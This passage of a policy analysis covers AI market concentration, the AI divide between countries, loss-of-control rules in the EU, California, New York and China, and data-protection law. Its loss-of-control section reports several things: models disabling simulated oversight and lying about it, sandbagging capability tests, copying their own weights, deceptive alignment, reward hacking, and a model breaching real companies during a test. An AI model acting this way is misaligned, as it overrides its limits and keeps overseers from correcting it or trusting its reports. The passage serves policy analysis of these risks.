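Similar rules have been in force in Britain since January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. By January 2026 it had designated none, and that month the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate AI and cloud providers.

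Less has been agreed outside finance. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires hospitals, cloud companies and firms like Cloudflare to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't give health regulators the power to supervise a supplier on the grounds that too many hospitals depend on it.

### Is it easier to oversee a few developers?

Competition authorities generally want more suppliers, but a regulator who has to inspect the most capable models might prefer three developers to thirty, particularly if the inspectors need rare technical skills.

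Market concentration could improve or worsen safety. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that frontier companies have an incentive to under-evaluate and under-report risks so that they can release models sooner, and that competition for market share makes this worse. On that view, a monopolist could take more time. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how concentration might instead lead companies to reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A few companies with monopoly profits would have more to spend on research than many with thin margins, and could use their size to get better terms from chip makers and attract scarce researchers.

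The market in late 2026 doesn't fit either account very well. It has few leading developers, but they still race each other, and they have funded much of that race with investors' money rather than monopoly profits.

Market concentration might still make agreement easier. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model depends partly on what its competitors do, and a company can keep track of three competitors much more easily than thirty. But competition law exists to prevent agreements like one among rivals to hold back a product. Developers would probably want assurance from the authorities before they signed one, and the joint statement of 2024 offers none.

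So far the measures mostly avoid this conflict, because no authority in these cases has tried to split up a frontier developer. The CMA and the Commission want customers to be able to leave a supplier or use two at once. This makes customers less dependent on any one supplier and gives them a backup, without adding a new developer to inspect.

Open-weight models are harder to reconcile with close oversight. Each release gives customers another alternative to the leading companies, but it also puts a capable model permanently beyond the reach of inspectors. With open-weight models a few months behind the leading ones, a government that persuaded the three leading developers to withhold a dangerous capability might not have long before someone else released a model that had it.

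## What has been agreed on inequality between countries?

The Report describes two ways in which general-purpose AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. One is the AI R&D divide, the difference in countries' ability to develop AI. The other is unequal adoption, covered in the Report's labour market section, which concerns who uses AI first and how this affects work in other countries in the meantime. Cheap chatbots could speed up adoption in poor countries without narrowing the R&D divide.

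### Who can develop AI?

The International AI Safety Report identifies computing power as a main driver of the R&D divide. In November 2024, a top-tier chip such as Nvidia's H100 typically cost $20,000–30,000, and developers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years.

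Skilled AI workers tend to move to where the computing power is. The United States has the largest share of elite AI researchers and is the most popular destination for those who move. Researchers who stay in poorer countries often need a partner abroad to get computing time or to publish in a leading journal, and visa rules keep some of them away from the main conferences. India has done better than most, with its concentration of skilled AI workers rising by 263% since 2016.

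A university that can't afford to train a model can download one, but its developers will have trained it mostly on English and a few other languages. Such models tend to be less accurate in languages with other scripts, grammars or tones.

Poorer countries take part in AI development, often through what the Report calls "ghost work". People label images, clean data and rate a model's answers, mostly out of public view. They earn an income, but often on short contracts with heavy workloads and little protection. Some have to look at graphic material, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The platforms that offer this work also move from country to country in search of cheaper labour, so a government that raised standards alone could lose the jobs. Governments therefore have good reason to agree on minimum standards, but the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi doesn't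 mention these workers.

### Who gains from using AI?

Companies in rich countries may automate first, which would raise their profits and attract more investment. They may also stop sending work abroad. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $30 an hour in Sacramento and $6 in Nairobi. Moving the job to Nairobi saves $24 an hour. If AI does nine-tenths of the work at almost no cost, a person does only six minutes of each hour's work, which costs $3 in Sacramento and 60 cents in Nairobi. The saving falls to $2.40, which may not cover the cost of running an office on another continent.

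The International AI Safety Report cites a study suggesting that this is most likely in countries where a large share of workers provide outsourced IT services, such as customer service and copywriting. It does not reach a conclusion about the overall effect on poorer countries.

### The gap in 2026

AI computing power is still concentrated in very few countries. Of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, 75% are in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in all other countries, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), which covers the UN panel's first report. Of the notable models the panel counted, American institutions produced 59 and companies produced 91%. The International AI Safety Report gave the US figure as a share, 56% of notable models in 2023, so the two figures don't show whether the US lead has grown.

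In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South used generative AI, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). Microsoft had estimated 24.7% and 14.1% for the second half of 2025. If both sets of figures use the same method, the gap grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points. The South also fell slightly further behind in relative terms, since use grew by about 15% there and 17% in the North.

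### Build, borrow or share the profits?

Almost every government says it wants to close the AI divide, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some want to build models at home, while others would accept cheap access to foreign models. A third, less discussed aim is a share of the profits.

The best argument for a country building its own AI is control, because a country that relies on a foreign model has little say over the model's price, safeguards or continued availability. In 2026, US restrictions on access to advanced models, since lifted, prompted calls in India for faster work on its own AI. But keeping up with the leading developers would cost more every year, and most governments could not do it for long.

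The UN panel's second brief, from November 2026, favours more modest routes to AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and should choose based on the problem they want to solve. Adapting a language model can be done at modest cost with an open model, rented computers and carefully chosen local data. Of these, the panel thinks data is the most reusable and currently attracts the least investment. Most announcements are about chips instead.

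Access to AI doesn't guarantee that it works well or safely in every language, however. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by a UN innovation network, reports documented benefits from AI applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture. It also reports that AI performs much worse in many languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A clinic that adopts a chatbot tested mainly in English may therefore get worse advice and weaker safeguards when using it in another language. The panel recommends tests written with native speakers, which a country needs whether it builds its own model or uses one built elsewhere.

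According to *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026), the summits' organising theme had become the spread and adoption of AI by the time of the New Delhi summit. Supporters call this "democratic diffusion", which The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* contrasts with a focus on the concentration of resources.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that how states should build AI capacity or attract investment is a political question, and that promising balanced analysis doesn't make it a scientific one. This seems right, since researchers can establish that adapting a model for Moroccan Arabic costs less than training one from scratch, but not how much Morocco should pay to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

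Unlike building or borrowing, sharing the profits could replace at least some of the wages that Nairobi loses when an insurer moves work back to its own country. It would also be the hardest aim to agree on, because the money would have to come from the countries and companies that are ahead.

### What has been promised, and what has been paid?

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The United States led the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the July resolution, on international cooperation in capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. Neither is binding, and the July resolution did not create a fund. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 signatory countries.

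In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Secretary-General Guterres for voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building. His report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion. In February 2026 he was still calling for the money, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

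AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, and fair access was a prominent theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That week the American science adviser Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A voluntary fund would fall well short of global governance, but the United States still seems unlikely to be its first donor.

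The proposed fund also has a limited aim. Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers, from 0 ("AI nascent") to 4 ("AI developers"). Tier 0 countries often have unreliable electricity and internet and very few experts. Tier 1 countries usually have a national AI strategy, some basic computing in universities and a few trial projects. The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Only tier 4 countries train their own large models, so even complete success would leave the R&D divide between leaders and followers mostly as it is. Reaching tier 1 would still be a real improvement for a country where nobody can judge whether a foreign product works.

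The report suggests some unusual ways to raise the money. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one. Another model is the vaccine bond, in which donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10–20 years and investors provide the money at once in return for later repayment. Their legal force would make these pledges much firmer than those usually made at summits.

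The largest announcement came in April 2025, when a summit in Kigali resolved to set up a $60 billion African fund from public, private and philanthropic sources. A few months later, the United Nations report warned that many aspects of such announcements were preliminary, and that several did not clearly identify where the money would come from. It added that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the recent announcements, even if the African fund covered the whole continent.

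Akinwumi Adesina, the former president of the African Development Bank, has since proposed another fund, this one of $10 billion (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). He would probably not need to propose it if the $60 billion had arrived. The bank warned in November that Africa was gaining little from the worldwide boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

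The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. A UNDP press release (2026) says officials met in October to move it "from launch to delivery", starting with five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. The initiative aims at "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for a decade, which means arranging funding from governments, banks and investors without necessarily adding any. The partners say this could contribute to 25 million jobs. That is $400 a job ($10 billion ÷ 25 million), so most of the cost would have to come from other sources.

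Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, started at the Paris summit and seems to be the main product of the platform announced in the Paris Statement. France, several foundations and companies including Google committed $400 million at the launch, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026).

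India has made the most visible progress, using its own money. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme with a budget of about $1.2 billion, subsidises chip rental from private data centres for researchers and start-ups. By late 2025, more than 38,000 chips were available at about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. A university team could use eight of them for a month for around $4,000. The government also gave the start-up Sarvam the use of about 4,000 chips for six months, and Sarvam presented its own large language model at the New Delhi summit. This is some evidence against the Report's finding that attempts to close the divide have failed. But India has a huge technology workforce and a budget that few poor countries could match.

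Shared computing in Africa is at an earlier stage. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced plans in 2025 for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and another 9,000 in other African countries. As a business, it has to charge enough to cover its costs. UNDP has studied six computing sites hosted by African countries to learn how to turn equipment into lasting capability.

The AI Impact Summit declaration sets no funding, deadline or number of chips for New Delhi's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, so it is hard to say what delivering the charter would involve. The declaration also sets none of these for the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. Partnership on AI plans to track what has come of each summit's commitments, but it can't measure progress on these two without targets.

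The table sets these measures against the three aims and grades them on the scale of commitment.

| Measure | Money announced | Stage reached | Main aim | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN capacity-building resolution | None | Adopted July 2024 | Access | 1 |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | Proposal, still seeking money in February 2026 | Access | 1 |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Resolution to set it up, April 2025 | Building | 3 |
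| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year | Preparing for the first five countries, October 2026 | Access | 3 |
| Current AI | $400 million | Founders' commitments, February 2025 | Building on open tools | 3 |
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion | Pledge, September 2026 | Access | 3 |
| New Delhi charter | None | Noted in the summit declaration, February 2026 | Access | 1 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion | More than 38,000 chips for rent | Building | 3 |

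The African fund gets the same grade as India's programme because the scale ignores delivery.

None of the eight is mainly about sharing profits. The closest thing comes from a company, Anthropic, which said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). That stake is worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion of Anthropic's value, far more than the UN is asking for. Its effect on inequality between countries depends on how much of the money goes abroad.

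### How many chips would the money buy?

The African fund is the largest on paper, but the resolution to set it up provides no money. Current AI's $400 million is a better starting point because named donors committed it. The calculation uses the full amount, which may be too high because the donors may not have paid all of it.

At the Report's 2024 prices of $20,000 to $30,000 per chip, $400 million buys between 13,300 and 20,000 chips. That would have been enough to train a leading model in 2024, when developers used thousands or tens of thousands, but it is much less impressive now. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that Colossus 2, his company's data centre in Tennessee, would have 550,000 chips in its first batch. That is 27 to 41 times as many, and the chips are newer and faster. India's 38,000 chips equal about 7% of that batch.

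| Sum | Chips at $20,000–30,000 each | Share of the first batch at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, $400 million | 13,300–20,000 | 2–4% |
| UN fund, $3 billion | 100,000–150,000 | 18–27% |
| African fund, $60 billion | 2–3 million | 360–550% |

The last row shows that the number of chips African countries can buy depends heavily on whether the money arrives. They could buy several times as many chips as that first batch with $60 billion, but less than a twentieth of it with the sums donors have actually committed. If the 54 African countries divided Current AI's $400 million equally, each could buy 250 to 370 chips, which would suit a good university laboratory.

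The calculation also leaves out the cost of buildings, networks, cooling, staff and replacements for worn-out chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need up to 14 megawatts day and night, before cooling. The electricity might be affordable, but a steady supply is harder to arrange in a country with frequent power cuts. The Report cites estimates that basic electricity and internet infrastructure would cost billions in a country like Nigeria. Prices have also changed since 2024, and a fund could rent chips instead of buying them.

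The comparison is a little unfair to Current AI, which doesn't exist to buy chips. The same $400 million might do far more good if spent on data in languages that the big developers neglect, though it would not produce a rival to the leading American models.

### Will falling prices close the gap?

AI prices are falling about 13-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. This is probably the best reason for optimism about poorer countries, since no fund could cut prices that fast.

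Average income in the United States is about 40 times Kenya's. If AI prices keep falling 13-fold a year, and price is the only obstacle, any given AI service becomes as affordable in Kenya as it was in the United States 1.44 years, or about 17 months, earlier (13^1.44 ≈ 40). That delay hardly matters to a rural clinic that wants help reading X-rays, but it matters more to a firm bidding against an American competitor, which will have a better service by then.

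But price is not the only obstacle, since the gap in use persists even though leading chatbots already have free versions. Boechat reports that about two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. A cheaper model would not help them, and would do little for people whose language it handles badly.

Lower prices for using AI don't make it cheap to train the next leading model. If training costs keep growing two- to threefold a year, they will be 32 to 243 times as high in five years. Kenya could have excellent, almost free AI in every school and still have no influence over how it works. Developing countries seem well aware of this. In September 2026 they called for a greater role in shaping AI rules, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

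As AI gets cheaper for everyone, an insurer in Sacramento can more easily do without its office in Nairobi. The claims handlers there could lose their jobs to AI even if they could afford the same AI as their employer.

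## What has been agreed on loss of control?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to plan for losing control of their models. The summit declarations contain no requirement as firm. However, the laws largely let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. They mainly cover AI systems that escape human control, and do much less to address people gradually ceasing to exercise that control.

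### How people could lose control

For active loss of control to occur, an AI system must be able to undermine human control and must actually do so. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report says a system might do this because somebody wants it to. That person might intend harm, hope to protect the system from interference, or believe that AI should take over from humanity. The 2026 Report adds that people who become attached to a chatbot may want to free it from its restrictions. Nobody knows how common these motives are.

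Most research on loss of control concerns the unintended form, in which the system is misaligned. Developers can cause misalignment by rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, people had too little time to judge an AI system's summaries properly, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, often with invented quotations. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

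Neither system tried to escape anyone's control. They are relevant here because most goals are easier to reach when nobody can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. Some mathematical models support this argument, but key ones falsely assume that every possible way of generalising from training is equally likely. The models show that the concern is coherent, but not how probable it is.

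Deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system at first appears well behaved, would be especially hard to deal with. A dog told off for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off only while its owner is at home. Similarly, an AI system that can recognise tests could behave well only during them.

Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, the environment in which people use the system, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A model is less dangerous when it answers customers' questions than when it manages a company's cloud account, where it could set up new servers and copy itself to them. This condition matters for policy because a hospital that can't retrain a model can still limit its permissions.

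Passive loss of control can happen without any misbehaviour. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle 2,400 claims a day, and one supervisor can overrule any decision. In an eight-hour day she has 12 seconds for each claim, so she approves nearly everything. She could still switch the system off at any time. But if banks, courts and ministries all worked this way and had lost the staff who used to make the decisions, it could be very difficult to take back control.

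### What the evidence showed by late 2026

The January 2025 Report found that existing AI could not undermine human control. The February 2026 Report found that models showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

The early signs came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and agents still failed on longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that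 would take a person about half an hour.

That part of the 2026 Report was soon out of date. By late 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The breach of Hugging Face was not the only incident outside the laboratory. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, and that in September Google said one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as part of the test.

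Google's case looks more like a mistake about the limits of an exercise than an attempt to escape. The difference probably matters little to the three companies, but it matters for predicting what a more capable model would do, because clearer instructions and a better-sealed test environment might prevent a mistake but not deliberate evasion. As with the Hugging Face breach, nothing suggests that any developer had no way to regain control.

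### How a threshold works

Developers' main tool against loss of control is the capability threshold. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a useful example, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could produce successors faster than people can check them. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the process has four steps:

1. OpenAI defines the capability. A model reaches "High" if it is worth a mid-career assistant to every researcher, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about 4 weeks instead of 20.
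2. Staff test the model, first with automated tests and then, where necessary, with more thorough studies.
3. An internal safety group reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision.
4. OpenAI responds. At High, it must protect the model more strictly against theft. At Critical, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

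OpenAI applied this process to GPT-5 in August 2025. The tests included reproducing published research and solving problems that had each delayed one of the company's own projects by at least a day. GPT-5 did modestly better than its predecessors, but OpenAI judged it to be below High for self-improvement, so that threshold didn't prevent its release. The model still needed stricter safeguards because OpenAI treated it as High for biology. The company used the other branch of the process in August 2026, in the partial pause over Astra's cyber capabilities.

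The procedure is sensible, but it relies on tests, and a model that recognises a test and underperforms could score below a threshold it actually exceeds. Separate thresholds may also miss combinations of capabilities, since a model that is fairly good at hacking, planning and hiding its actions might be more dangerous than one that excels at only one of them. Bengio and colleagues also find it difficult to say at what capability level a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory.

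### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the EU defines them. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety rules said they expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

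The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed, although Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* points out that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

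Every signatory has to assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Loss of control here means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the Report's definition, this one doesn't require that control be hard to regain, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face fits it more easily.

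The Code also requires signatories to list other possible systemic risks. The examples they must draw on include wider societal risks, such as those to privacy, the environment and economic security, and those from concentration of power. These examples loosely cover much of the Report's list. But a risk counts only if the company itself judges that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Call-centre jobs lost to small, cheap models would not meet the first condition, so the company would have no further duty under the Code to deal with them.

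For loss of control, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They must also estimate when they expect to reach the next tier, which could give regulators some warning. They then estimate the probability and severity of harm, and allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

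A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. This resembles the promise companies made at Seoul, but now a regulator can check how they carry it out. The company still sets the tiers and defines "acceptable", though it has to justify both.

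### The EU's first test of its powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the Commission's first choice of enforcement tool.

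The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their models under control and raised the possibility of a recall in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

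By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company has made since. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December.

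It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question for models that escape a testing environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on the answer. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers doesn't fit clearly into either category. If the exemption applies, the EU's strictest rules on AI models would not cover some of the clearest real cases so far of AI acting outside its developers' control.

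### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. China's national framework for AI safety is guidance. The table compares their provisions on loss of control with the EU's, using the scale of commitment.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Main requirement | Maximum penalty | Level |
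|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of the most capable models | Assess the risk and keep it acceptable | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 5 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | 5 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 5 |
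| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Developers, service providers and users | Recommendations to keep AI under human control | None | 1 |

California's SB 53 requires the framework to explain the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the danger that they get round oversight. The EU Act may not cover such internal use.

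Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach of another company's computers rarely injures anyone, so an incident like the one involving Hugging Face might not have to be reported unless it involved deception.

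Neither California's law nor New York's limits what a model may be able to do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators agreed to remove the ban. A developer could follow a weak framework and still comply with both laws. The penalties are also small for large companies. California could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine it $600 million.

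The Chinese framework, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, is unusually direct about the danger. One of its principles is to prevent a loss of control that could threaten human survival. But companies face no penalty for ignoring it, and China's binding rules on generative AI deal mostly with content.

The laws and the Code don't mean quite the same thing by loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list SB 53 and the Code among the legal texts that address the subject, but Apollo Research, the safety organisation where they work, says on its *All Governances Papers* page that policymakers lack a shared and usable understanding of the term. A company that operates in both the EU and California could have to report an incident to the EU but not to California.

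### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers have agreed across borders more easily than governments have. In April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and government bodies, including participants from the United States and China, met in Singapore. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), builds on the International AI Safety Report and divides technical research into three areas.

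The first area is assessing risk, which includes better ways to measure dangerous capabilities. The second is developing systems that people can trust, by specifying what a system should do and checking that it does it. The third is control, which covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves, for example with reliable ways to shut it down.

The document argues that rivals can share some of this work without losing an advantage, much as competing aircraft manufacturers benefit from sharing safety information. That seems right for shutdown mechanisms, but research on understanding models can also help make them more capable. The consensus counts as level 2 because it sets research priorities, but nobody committed to funding any of the research.

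### Who decides when a model is too dangerous?

Companies still have no common threshold. A model that made every researcher much more productive but couldn't replace any team would cross OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, but not Google's or Anthropic's thresholds for automated research. Neither the Code nor the American laws would remove this difference, because each company defines its own limits.

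There is no common response either. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Their support is notable because Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause partly because it feared that competitors would carry on. But their support does not commit them to a pause, which would require the companies to agree on what would trigger it, how long it would last and how each could check that the others had stopped.

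The Commission can provide some outside judgment, since it may run its own evaluations and order a recall, but its capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That is roughly two to seven people for each company the Code's drafters expected it to cover, and the drafters wanted 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030 and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

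The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. However, this access begins after release, and signatories can withhold it for a model similar to one already found safe.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups argue that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) replies that access alone won't be enough, because developers also decide what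 "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that outsiders can compare them.

Her proposal would make it easier to see when one company had stopped testing much earlier than another. Regulators would still need the expertise to judge whether it had stopped too soon.

### When people stop checking

These thresholds are of little help to the insurer's supervisor, who has 12 seconds for each claim. Testing the model can't show how closely people at another company will check its answers. The Code's definition doesn't fit her case well either, because she can still shut the system down.

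The measure that comes closest is elsewhere in the AI Act. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act requires that people be able to oversee a system and override it. It specifically mentions automation bias, and it requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties are enforceable, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for these uses until December 2027. They also apply only to listed uses, which include pricing life or health insurance but generally not settling claims.

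Even in a listed use, a company might comply by appointing a trained supervisor and then give her too many cases to review carefully. A stronger rule could set a minimum time for reviewing each decision, or require companies to insert deliberately wrong answers and measure how many the reviewer catches. If she approved 45 out of 50 wrong answers, her employer would know that she was providing little real oversight. Such checks would cost money and slow the work down, so competitive pressure discourages them.

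Society as a whole could become unable to manage without AI even if each organisation handed over only a reasonable number of decisions. No rule for individual companies would deal with this cumulative problem. Researchers have studied it less than active loss of control, so legislators would have little evidence about where to set a limit.

### Is the risk too speculative for binding rules?

Some experts think AI will never have the capabilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Researchers have described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only in broad outline. The International AI Safety Report notes that loss of control need not be disastrous, giving the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. On the sceptical view, binding rules are sure to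 impose costs but the harm they are meant to prevent is uncertain, and rules written too early may require the wrong tests for years.

Sceptics can also interpret the incidents of 2026 in their favour. People noticed the Hugging Face breach and stopped it, and better network security might have prevented it. A break-in to a company's computers by an AI agent is not evidence that an agent could take over a power grid, let alone a country.

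The reply draws on the evidence dilemma, which is that clear evidence may arrive too late for anyone to prepare if AI improves very quickly and misaligned systems hide their misalignment. The UN's scientific panel concluded that stopping one breach gives no assurance about more capable agents. In early 2026, the available evidence still suggested that agents could not operate autonomously for long, but within months developers were reporting real break-ins.

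The sceptical case is strongest against rules that would ban a whole type of model or halt development because of a theoretical argument, and much weaker against the rules legislators have actually passed. Most of those require companies to test their models, publish their plans and report incidents. These duties are fairly cheap for companies of this size, and they produce the evidence that sceptics say is missing. If a decade of incident reports showed nothing worse than a few contained break-ins, sceptics would have a much better argument for repealing these duties.

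## What covers the environment, privacy and copyright?

The summit declarations and the companies' frontier safety frameworks do little about privacy, copyright or the environment. But regulators can already order a developer to stop training on people's conversations, and authors can sue developers for copying their books, mostly under laws older than ChatGPT.

### How data-protection law applies to a chatbot

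The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is probably the strictest general privacy law that applies to AI developers. The glossary in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with such data, from collecting it to deleting it. The Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, leads the supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there.

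A developer processes personal data when it collects web pages that mention people, trains a model on those pages, and handles what users type. Each purpose needs a legal basis. For training, developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which applies if the company has a legitimate interest and needs the data to pursue it, and if the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest. This basis doesn't require consent, which no developer could get from everyone whose name appears on the web. People can still object, and the company has to tell them what it is doing with their data.

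In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training in some cases. It also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. If someone could plausibly extract people's data from a model, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the training data.

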